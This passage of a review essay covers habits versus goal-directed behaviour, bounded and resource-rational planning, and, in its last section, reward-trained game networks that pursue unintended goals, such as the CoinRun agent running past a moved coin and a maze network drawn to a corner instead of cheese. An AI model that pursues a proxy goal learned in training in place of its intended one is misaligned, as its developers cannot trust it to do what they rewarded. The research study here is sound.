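In the first experiment, students pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training. In the test, they pressed in 38% for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other. None of the three experiments found a reliable effect of practice. An unplanned analysis of the first experiment had hinted at an effect when it included only each student's first test, before they could learn from an earlier test. The third experiment was large enough to check this hint and did not confirm it.

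Some students did keep pressing, but when asked, they tended to say that pressing helped to produce the coins. They were wrong about the new rule, but pressing made sense given what they believed, so Molinero and colleagues classify these presses as goal-directed. An experimenter who looked only at the key presses would have mistaken the students' failure to notice the new rule for a habit.

### Too little time to prepare

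All these tests let people respond at their own pace. If practice does create habits, a person with time to think might stop them before they show. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this with the forced-response method. A person has to respond at a set moment, and the experimenter controls how much time they have to prepare by varying how long before that moment the symbol appears.

Researchers taught people four pairings of a symbol with a response, either in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the symbols. People gave the old response more often after long practice than after short practice, but only when they had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared. Luque and colleagues found something similar after devaluing a reward. People chose correctly, but when they had only half a second to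 respond, longer practice made it harder for them to switch away from the old response. With four seconds, this difficulty disappeared.

The usual interpretation is that the symbol automatically readies the practised response, and that goal-directed control replaces it if there is time. On this account, habits did not appear in the slow tests because goal-directed control had suppressed them. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reached a compatible conclusion when they reanalysed data on action slips, which are mistakes like driving to work on a day off. They found that habitual responses become active whatever a person's goal is.

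Time pressure alone is not enough to make people respond out of habit, however. De Wit's Dutch participants also took a rapid test, in which each image stayed on the screen for 0.8 seconds and they had to press only for the snack they still preferred. Each image appeared 27 times. Participants pressed about 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and the amount of training made no difference.

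The time limit may have been too long, since Hardwick's effect appeared at shorter times. The tests also differed in that de Wit's participants only had to hold back a press, while Hardwick's had to make a different one. Du and Haith found that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond at all. This could also explain the results with money and coins, since people in those experiments only had to avoid pressing a key.

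Suppression may not be the right description of what goals do. In the model from *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, the possible responses race towards a threshold, and the first to reach it wins. Habit gives a response a head start, while the person's current goals determine how fast each response advances. A simplified example, without the random variation and the competition between responses in the full model, shows how this works. Suppose the old response starts at 6 and gains 0.5 at each step, the new one starts at 0 and gains 2, and the threshold is 10:

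old response after *t* steps = 6 + 0.5*t*  
new response after *t* steps = 2*t*

The new response reaches 10 after five steps and the old one would need eight, so a person who can take her time responds correctly. If she has to respond after two steps, the old response is ahead by 7 to 4, and it stays ahead until the fourth step. In this model, the goal only needs time to overcome the head start, and nothing has to detect the habit and block it. The old response would also win if a distracted person settled for a lower threshold. With a threshold of 7, it would win after two steps even if nobody was hurrying her.

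A defender of the goal account could reply that people remember well-practised instructions faster, so a rushed person acts on an outdated instruction before recalling the new one. The forced-response results alone do not rule this out. No one has directly observed the supposed unexpressed habit, either. *The Habit Impulse* (Leeho, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current evidence can't determine whether it is observable, because a failure to find it might mean either that it is absent or that the measurements are too poor. Until researchers can measure it, they should not assume that a person who passes a slow devaluation test has a hidden habit.

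### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which model-based and model-free control lead to different choices throughout, so they didn't need to train people for days and then change the reward. The person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to screen X 70% of the time (the common transition) and to screen Y 30% of the time (the rare one). For B, the odds are reversed. On the second screen, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of giving a reward. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

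The rare transitions separate the two kinds of control. Suppose someone chooses A, happens to land on Y and wins. Under model-free control, the win raises the stored value of A, which makes her more likely to choose A again. Under model-based control, it raises the value of Y, and B is the better way to get there. If both screens were worth 0.5 before and Y is now worth 0.6, then:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53  
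value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

A person who plans even one step ahead should switch to B, although A has just led to a win. The next table shows the tendency expected under each kind of control, and under a habit that depends only on repetition.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free control | Model-based control | Repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Choose A again | Choose A again | Choose A again |
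| Rare transition, reward | Choose A again | Switch to B | Choose A again |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B | Choose A again |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch to B | Choose A again | Choose A again |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of control in people's choices. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from model-free control, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from model-based control. Many researchers have since measured how habitual or goal-directed a person is by where that person falls between the two patterns.

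Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) objected that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can produce the same mixture. They simulated players who always planned but believed, for example, that one of the first symbols was unlucky. Standard analyses wrongly indicated that these players used some model-free control. The researchers then gave real people clearer instructions, with a story that explained the rare transitions. In one version, the symbols were magic carpets that the wind sometimes blew to the wrong mountain. With these instructions, people's choices were almost entirely model-based.

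A player who misunderstands the task is pursuing a goal based on a false belief, like the students who misjudged when pressing earned coins. The objection does not prove that people never use stored values, since a vivid story may also encourage them to plan. But a mixed pattern is poor evidence of two systems unless the experimenter has checked how people understood the rules.

Even a genuine model-free component might not be a habit. Someone who merely repeats her previous choice picks A again whether or not it was rewarded, as the last column of the table shows. When researchers fit models to the task, they usually treat this tendency as a separate quantity. If habits come from repetition instead of stored values, as Miller and colleagues argue, the model-free score doesn't measure habit.

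### Habits in an ordinary day

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, studied habits outside the laboratory by giving students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted an action as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place.

By this definition, 35% of actions were habits in the first study, in which 70 students listed one action at a time. The share was 43% in the second study, in which 209 students could list several at once. The second figure is probably higher because people who can name only one action tend to name the one that needs their attention. Washing, dressing, going to bed and getting up were among the most habitual activities. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, put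 the share at about 45% and report a similar share outside student samples.

The students often thought about something else while performing habits. In the first study, they were thinking about what they were doing during 40% of habitual actions and 70% of other actions. In the second, the figures were 44% and 60%. These results support the idea that habits need little conscious guidance, but they do not show that habits are independent of goals. For example, a driver worrying about an exam may still turn back when she finds the road closed.

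Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, distinguished two roles of habit that earlier estimates had combined. Habit can start an action, as when getting home prompts someone to switch on the television, and it can also help someone carry out an action smoothly. The researchers questioned 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. Habit had started 65% of the actions people reported and helped them carry out 88%. People described 76% of their actions as in line with their intentions. Exercise was started by habit more often than other activities were, but it was carried out habitually less often.

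According to AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*, 46% of actions were both started by habit and intended.

| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

According to the press release, the 46% figure suggests that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that conflict with them. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if habit and intention were unrelated, about 49% of actions would be both started by habit and intended (0.65 × 0.76), slightly more than people reported. Most actions started by habit were intended (about 71%), but other actions were intended more often (about 86%).

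### What the two methods measure

Devaluation tests measure what people do when they no longer want an action's outcome, while diary studies mostly record actions whose outcomes people still want. Someone who makes coffee every morning without thinking about it adds to the count of habitual actions in a diary study. If she ran out of coffee beans and made tea, she would also pass a laboratory test of goal-directed control. A large share of the actions in diaries can therefore be habitual even if people show very few habits in the laboratory.

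Each method can also mismeasure habit. Wood, Quinn and Kashy's definition includes anything a person does daily in the same place, even if she decides to do it each time. Rebar's participants had to judge for themselves whether habit had started an action, which is hard to do. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* notes that people have to reflect on an automatic action to report it, which may interrupt the automatic process. In the laboratory, a few days of practice in a cubicle may be too little to match a routine that someone has followed at home for years. The participant also knows that she is in an experiment, and often hears about the change in reward just before the test.

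In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) combined the two approaches by running a devaluation test on people's own phones. In a game, 133 people could land a spaceship on a planet at any time of day to dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each landing cost a little gold. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, players got a message that the gold warehouse was full until the next day, so further landings could only lose them money.

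This time longer training did make a difference. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that, compared with the day before, landings fell by about 88% after short training and by 72% to 77% after long training. Nobody had to respond in a hurry, so an effect of practice can appear without time pressure. Even so, people with ten days of practice mostly stopped landing once it no longer brought a reward.

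The evidence for a habit in any one person is weaker. Gera and colleagues' score of each individual's sensitivity to devaluation did not differ between short and long training. Some people may have kept landing to make sure they met the game's minimum of five landings a day, which would make those landings goal-directed. The people who played most were more sensitive to devaluation rather than less, perhaps because they cared more about the gold and paid closer attention to whether they could still collect it.

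The same people later did the two-step task. Those with higher model-free scores were quicker to stop landing once the warehouse was full, whereas they should have kept landing if model-free control were the source of habits. Model-based scores did not predict who stopped. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and keen players may have both scored high on model-free control and stopped quickly. Still, the result does not support the common practice of using the model-free score to measure habit.

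## Board-game players who cannot look far ahead: bounded rationality

People can solve the two-step task by looking one step ahead, but board games are harder. A chess player may know all the rules and want only to win, but be unable to work out the best move. She has about thirty legal moves, and her opponent has about thirty replies to each, so looking ahead by just two moves for each side means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. If we know she wants to win, we can predict that she will avoid moves she can see are bad. To predict which of the others she will choose, we also need to know how far ahead she looks, what she overlooks and when she stops searching.

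Bounded rationality is decision-making by a system with limited time, information and computing power. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, ranks all the outcomes consistently and can calculate the best option. Competition Policy International dates the term itself to 1957, when Simon collected his papers in a book.

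### Good enough

Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes someone selling a house who may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. The seller settles on an acceptable price, for example $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. It rises when good offers come easily and falls when they are rare, so the search eventually ends. In 1956 Simon named this kind of procedure "satisficing".

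Simon also worked out what a perfectly rational seller would do. On any day, the right price to hold out for is the amount she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose three days remain, and each brings one offer that is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000 or $16,000. On the last day she has to take whatever comes, which is worth $14,000 on average. On the second day she should therefore hold out for more than $14,000. She has a one-in-three chance of getting $16,000 and otherwise waits, so at the start of that day she can expect:

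(1/3 × 16,000) + (2/3 × 14,000) ≈ $14,667

This is the price to hold out for on the first day. The arithmetic is easy, but the seller must know the chance of every offer on every remaining day. A satisficing seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts it, without estimating any probabilities.

Simon thought that chess players do something similar. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for lines leading to a clearly won position, and then checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100. He tried this on only two positions, and the method works only if players can recognise enough of the winning positions.

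A satisficing player's goal is a range of acceptable outcomes, and it doesn't determine which of them she reaches. If several moves are good enough, she plays whichever she examines first. As Simon pointed out, nobody can predict that move without a theory of the order in which she considers moves.

### The ant on the beach

The order in which the house seller receives offers is set from outside, by when buyers turn up. The surroundings play an even larger role in Simon's (1996) example, in *The sciences of the artificial*, of an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles. As it turns aside from a steep slope and goes round a pebble, it leaves a track so irregular that an observer might think it was following a complicated plan. Most of the track's complexity comes from the beach, and Simon suggested that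 much of the complexity of human behaviour likewise comes from the environment.

Raking the sand flat would test this. An ant that only avoids obstacles should then walk almost straight home, while one that had memorised a winding route should still follow it.

Knowing the goal and the environment is sometimes enough to predict behaviour. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes the "substantive" view of rationality that economists tend to take, in which the goals and the environment determine what it is rational to do. But an ant that could see the whole beach might choose a different route from one that discovers each pebble on reaching it, so to predict the ant's actual path, an observer also has to know what it can sense and what procedure it follows.

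### A search that misses things

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) investigated what procedure people follow when playing a game on a four-by-nine board. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for a person to search, but it is simple enough to model closely.

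The researchers' computer model chooses a move as follows:

1. It randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board, to represent lapses of attention.
2. It gives a position a quick score. Pieces near the centre, pairs and rows of three all count, with a different weight for each kind of pattern. The score is the player's weighted total minus the opponent's, plus some random noise.
3. It takes the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, adds the possible next moves and scores the results.
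4. It prunes (discards) any move that scores worse than the best one by more than a set threshold.
5. It updates the scores of the earlier positions, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. A different line may now look best.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5. After each round there is a fixed chance that the search stops, and the model then plays the move with the highest score.

Because of the first and fourth steps, the model can discard a move that would win at once, a blunder that people also make.

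The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the weights, the pruning threshold and the chance of overlooking a pattern. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated them separately for each of 40 people, using four-fifths of the person's moves, and tested the model on the rest. They did this five times, holding back a different fifth each time. The model predicted about 41% of the moves, far more than chance. After comparing it with 22 alternatives, they concluded that a model of people's choices needs the pattern scores, the search and the oversights.

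The model's settings, estimated from moves alone, also helped to predict how long people thought (an average correlation of 0.35) and, in another ten players, where they looked on the board (0.54). A model could match people's moves while choosing them in a very different way, so these further predictions make it more likely that people search in roughly the way the model does.

The researchers also tested how well the goal of winning explains people's decisions without any cognitive limits. They used an "oracle" that always makes a correct move and picks at random when several are equally good. It predicted people's decisions less well than the fitted model did.

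Thirty people then played over five sessions. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search, counting both players' moves. Depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and people overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights people gave to the patterns became slightly worse. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning further simply by taking longer. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, people also came to plan further and overlook fewer patterns. Their weights improved too, but had started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

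Presumably people's goal stayed the same throughout and the limits on their search changed. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) relate the study to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. In a memory test, experienced players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses for its scores. Van Opheusden's team suggests that better pattern recognition lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

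Deeper search does not always help. Another 30 people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit. It is unclear why extra time would make people less attentive.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is probably too high, because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates, although depth still increases with experience. Beginners may search even less deeply. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares this kind of expert search, about five moves deep, with a shallower search that scores positions more simply, and favours the shallower one for people new to a game.

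### Cutting off a line of play at a loss

In the four-in-a-row model, pruning depends on how much worse a move looks than the best alternative. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people also stop considering a sequence of moves when they reach a large loss, even if a larger gain follows.

In the experiment, 46 people moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move gained or lost a known amount, and people had to find the sequence of two to eight moves that would earn the most. With eight moves there are 2⁸, or 256, sequences. The largest gain was always 140. The largest loss was 140 for the first group, 100 for the second and 70 for the third.

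When the loss was 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it, so ignoring everything beyond the loss saved effort without lowering the best total a person could get. When the loss was 70, taking it and then the large gain left a person 70 ahead, but someone who stopped thinking at the loss would see only the −70.

The researchers modelled planning with two separate chances of stopping, one after a large loss and one everywhere else. The chance of stopping was higher after a large loss in 40 of the 46 people. That chance did not differ reliably between the groups, although pruning cost people more of their earnings when the loss was smaller. A model that always looked ahead to the end matched 77% of choices. The best model, which included pruning and one other influence, matched 91%.

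That further influence was an attraction to boxes that had usually been followed by reward. In one situation, people with one move left could either gain 20 or lose 20. They chose the loss about 40% of the time. The losing move took them to a box that normally led to the large gain, but they had no moves left to collect it.

A dislike of losses alone does not explain people's choices well. People weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but a model with this bias and no pruning fitted poorly, and adding the bias to the best model did not improve it. People would also accept a large loss to reach a gain in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid the same three moves when they came at the end of a five-move problem.

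Huys and colleagues call the pruning Pavlovian because the loss seems to trigger it automatically, whatever it costs. If so, an inherited kind of response was operating inside goal-directed planning. The wish to earn money explains why people planned, and limited capacity explains why they could not examine all 256 sequences, but neither explains why they kept pruning at the loss when doing so reduced their earnings.

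### When more thinking stops paying

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea of limited thinking into a calculation. Of all the procedures a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of using it:

best procedure = the *h* that maximises E[payoff from *h*] − E[cost of *h*]

E stands for the expected (average) value. The cost is the time and mental capacity that a person could have used for something else. For a search that can stop at any point, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) states the corresponding rule that another unit of work is worthwhile if the expected improvement is greater than its cost.

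Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each position offers three sensible moves. Searching one move deep means examining 3 positions, two moves deep 3 + 9 = 12, and three moves deep 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. Suppose also that the player loses 0.1 points for each position examined, and that each extra move of depth improves the expected payoff by less than the one before.

| Search depth | Positions examined | Expected payoff | Cost of search | Payoff minus cost |
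|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 0.3 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 62 | 1.2 | 60.8 |
| 3 | 39 | 70 | 3.9 | **66.1** |
| 4 | 120 | 75 | 12.0 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 363 | 78 | 36.3 | 41.7 |

The player should stop searching at a depth of three. The third level adds 8 points, with a penalty of 2.7 for the extra search. Searching a fourth level would help her win more often, but it would leave her worse off because it adds only 5 points and has a penalty of 8.1.

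A player who did this calculation before every move would use up the effort she was trying to save. In 1955 Simon considered weighing payoff against the effort of searching, but objected that organisms do not generally know how much effort a search will take. Lieder and Griffiths reply that they don't need to know, because people usually already have a good rule from evolution and learning and only have to follow it. Satisficing can be such a rule, since economists have shown that taking the first good-enough option is optimal for some problems in which information is costly.

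People adjust how far they plan in ways that fit this view. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. Their first plans best matched a simulated planner that looked exactly as far as the problem required. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people plan less when chance plays a larger part, which makes sense because a plan is less useful if chance may disrupt it.

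### Catching a ball without predicting its path

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that many simple rules work because they exploit some regularity in the environment, not because they approximate a better calculation. His best-known example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. In principle, she could calculate where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Under Gigerenzer's simpler rule, she keeps her eyes on the ball once it is high in the air and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant.

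Geometry explains why this works. Let *h* be the ball's height above her eyes, *d* its horizontal distance from her and θ the angle of her gaze:

h / d = tan θ

If θ stays constant, *d* has to shrink in proportion to *h*. When the ball has fallen to eye level, *h* is 0, so *d* is also 0 and the ball has reached her. She can ignore the wind and the spin if she can run fast enough.

The rule and the calculation predict different paths. A fielder who has worked out the landing point can run straight there and wait, while one who follows the rule adjusts her speed at each moment and should arrive at the same time as the ball. This second fielder may also be poor at saying where a ball will land if she has to stand still. Both fielders run because they want to catch the ball, and would presumably stop if a teammate called for it.

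Lieder and Griffiths consider their approach a version of Gigerenzer's, since a rule that suits the environment and takes little effort would score well in their calculation. But unlike the geometric explanation of the fielder's success, a resource-rational explanation needs a number for how heavily to weigh the effort of thinking, and someone has to explain where that number comes from.

### Costs chosen to fit

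The source of that figure matters because, in the search-tree example, changing the penalty per position changes the best search depth, even when the payoffs stay the same.

| Depth at which the player stops | Cost per position that makes this the best choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1.33 |
| 2 | Between 0.30 and 1.33 |
| 3 | Between 0.06 and 0.30 |
| 4 | Between 0.012 and 0.06 |
| 5 | Less than 0.012 |

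An observer who decides how burdensome thinking is for the player after watching the game can make any of these depths look optimal. This objection resembles the one about goals, that some goal will fit practically any behaviour. The two problems also combine, because a player who stops early may find thinking burdensome or may not care much about winning, and an observer can't tell which from the stopping point alone.

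An observer can test this explanation by holding the cost per position fixed while the payoffs change. If a player stops at depth three when a win is worth 100 points, her cost per position is at most about 0.30 points. If a win is then worth 1,000 points and all the expected payoffs are ten times larger, the fourth level adds 50 points and costs her at most about 24 (81 positions at 0.30 each), so she should search at least that far. If she still stops at three, the explanation has failed, unless the observer claims that her cost per position has risen.

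Several commentators raised this problem with Lieder and Griffiths. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes warned that freedom in specifying the resources that thinking uses could undo the benefits of the method. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford noted that researchers variously measure these resources in information, steps of calculation or neural activity. Some assume a fixed limit on the resources and others a penalty that rises with use, and these versions predict different responses when the environment changes. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that the limits are difficult to identify, because a poor result may come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both. They answered that researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them.

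A perceptual illusion illustrates the danger. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described how people who lift a heavy box on its own, and then together with two light ones, report that the single box feels heavier than all three, although it cannot be. These critics argued that limited resources should make a judgement less accurate, but should not push it in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths produced a model that reproduces the illusion if people start with certain expectations about the volume and density of boxes. This shows that such an explanation is possible, but not that people have those expectations.

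The same caution applies to Kruglanski and Szumowska's claim that habit is goal pursuit under constraints. Someone could say that the longer-trained mice kept pressing for an unwanted drink because reconsidering would have taken too much effort. Without a measurement of that effort, this only redescribes the result. Even if a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks explains why animals form habits, evolution or past learning may have settled that trade-off. That would explain how the habit formed, but it would not mean that the mouse is now pressing to get the drink.

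When an experiment sets the gains and losses, the calculated best strategy can differ from what people do. In one kind of task, people try to earn as many points per second as possible by judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Time spent on one judgement leaves less for the next, so researchers can calculate the best moment to decide. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much evidence before deciding. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, the loss from pruning increased from group to group, yet people did not prune less. A defender can reply that stopping at large losses is beneficial on average over a lifetime, and Lieder and Griffiths do argue that occasional errors can't refute their approach. To support that reply, researchers would have to measure how often the rule helps outside the laboratory.

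A partial remedy is to check whether a prediction holds under many different assumptions about how demanding thinking is. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) does this for a theory of how people learn sequences. The researchers simulated learners with five different memory limits and a range of computation limits, to see whether the main predictions depended on one carefully chosen setting. A prediction that survives this test is harder to dismiss as the result of tuning, although the test does not show how demanding thinking actually is for a person.

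In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games in which players had limited time and lost if their clock ran out. To estimate how much thinking could help in a given position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. Players thought for longer in positions where the deeper search improved the move more, and this relationship was stronger in better players. The researchers also used the games to measure how much using up clock time disadvantages a player. A simple model that included this measurement reproduced the general pattern of when people thought for longer.

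This is better evidence for goal pursuit under constraints than a penalty for thinking chosen to match the players' thinking times. It is still limited because the model captured the pattern but not its exact size, and searching deeper may help a chess program in different positions from those where it helps a person. The clock also limits time, not mental effort. To test the claim about habits, researchers would have to measure the effort of reconsidering a practised action in one task, then use that figure, unchanged, to predict when the same people will stop working for a reward they no longer want.

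## Neural networks trained by reward to play games

When a neural network plays a game well, its developers know what they rewarded, but not what, if anything, the network is trying to achieve. A neural network is a program whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, turn an input such as a picture of the screen into an output such as a move. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust these weights. Developers also use it on language models, but it is easier to see what a network has learned in games, because an experimenter can rearrange the whole game world.

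### What reward changes

Many training methods adjust the weights, θ, by a rule of roughly this form:

θ ← θ + αA ∇log π(move | screen)

Here π is the policy, which gives the probability of the move on that screen. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest, α is a small step size, and *A* is how much better the game went than expected. The network becomes more likely to make the same move on similar screens if the game went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse.

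Reward enters the rule only through *A*, so training strengthens whatever computation produced a successful move, regardless of why the move succeeded. If the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end, a network that looks for the coin and one that simply heads right earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either network.

For the same reason, experimenters cannot directly apply the devaluation test used on rats to these networks. A rat can learn that it now dislikes a food before it sees the lever again. A network that sees only the screen would play as before if someone changed the coin's value from 10 to −10 after training, even if it contained an elaborate search for coins. Experimenters have instead moved the rewarded object, edited the network's internal signals, or built networks that receive their goal as an input.

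### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have worked. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

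Even a player that ignores coins will pick up many of them on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a network trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained network may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralization" because the network keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them for the wrong goal. The network does not seem to have been aiming for the end of the level, the most natural candidate for that goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, a network aiming for the end should have stopped there, but this one went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

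The network has a second output, an estimate of future reward, which training uses to calculate *A*. This estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical game with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the character went through. The part of the network that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had therefore learned different things, which makes it hard to name one goal for the whole network.

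A habit of moving right would explain the run through the wall more simply, since a habit needs no destination. The network could also have the goal of getting as far right as possible. A level where it must first walk a long way left before it can go right would help to distinguish these explanations. A network with that goal should take the detour, while one with only the habit should get stuck, as Hershberger's chicks did when they had to walk away from food to reach it.

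A third possibility is that the network has several tendencies and the situation determines which one it follows. Its behaviour in another of the team's games suggests this. The network earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

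In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. These changes help because the update rule depends on reward, and running right earns less reward than seeking the coin once it sometimes misses the coin.

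*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the same failure in networks trained on randomly generated grid-world levels. Methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the network earns, were more robust, presumably because they pick the levels where pursuing a wrong goal loses the most reward.

### Cheese or corner

The best evidence that one network can have several tendencies comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network went for the cheese in some mazes and towards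 the corner in others.

A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. If the network were planning around the effort of the journey, only the number of steps should matter. It seems to have responded to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if a wall stood in between.

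Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers replaced the signals in these 11 channels with signals from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. The network is therefore partly retargetable in Flint's sense, though places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese also worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

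Further edits changed one tendency without changing the other. Subtracting the signals that the cheese normally adds made the network less likely to head for the cheese. Adding signals associated with the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and the researchers could do both at once. Subtracting the cheese signals is not quite a devaluation test, because it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit may have kept the network from detecting the cheese rather than lowered the cheese's value as a goal.

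Alexander Turner, who supervised this study, had earlier developed an account of such behaviour, called shard theory, with Quintin Pope. According to this theory, reward training builds up many separate influences on decisions, or "shards". Each shard grows stronger when it leads to reward in certain situations, and similar situations activate it again. On this view, the maze network has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and the layout of the maze affects which of them prevails. Unlike a simple habit, a shard can steer towards something by different routes.

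A sceptic could describe the same behaviour with a single goal that gives points for cheese and the corner and subtracts points for distance, and the moves alone can't rule this out. The edits are some evidence for shard theory, because the two tendencies could be adjusted separately. But the statistical model still mispredicted more than one maze in six, so neither description fully explains the network's route.

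Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such tendencies build up in 108 newly trained networks. Each learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then had a second round of training with a different object. The researchers put the networks in mazes with two objects, many of which they had never met, and recorded which one they reached first. They gave each object a score *s* for each network and assumed that:

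chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the network should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the network should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit a network that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the network chose more often in 89.73% of the other pairs.

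These networks behaved consistently in unfamiliar mazes, although nothing in training had required them to. But a network could produce a consistent ranking without representing a goal, for example by responding strongly to crosses and weakly to rings.

The scores also depended on the order of training. Features of the first object kept some of their influence after the second round, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, the second object's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. These findings fit shard theory's claim that past rewards leave lasting, separate influences. But it is hard to guess in advance which influence will form. In Brown and Young's networks, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow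 gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

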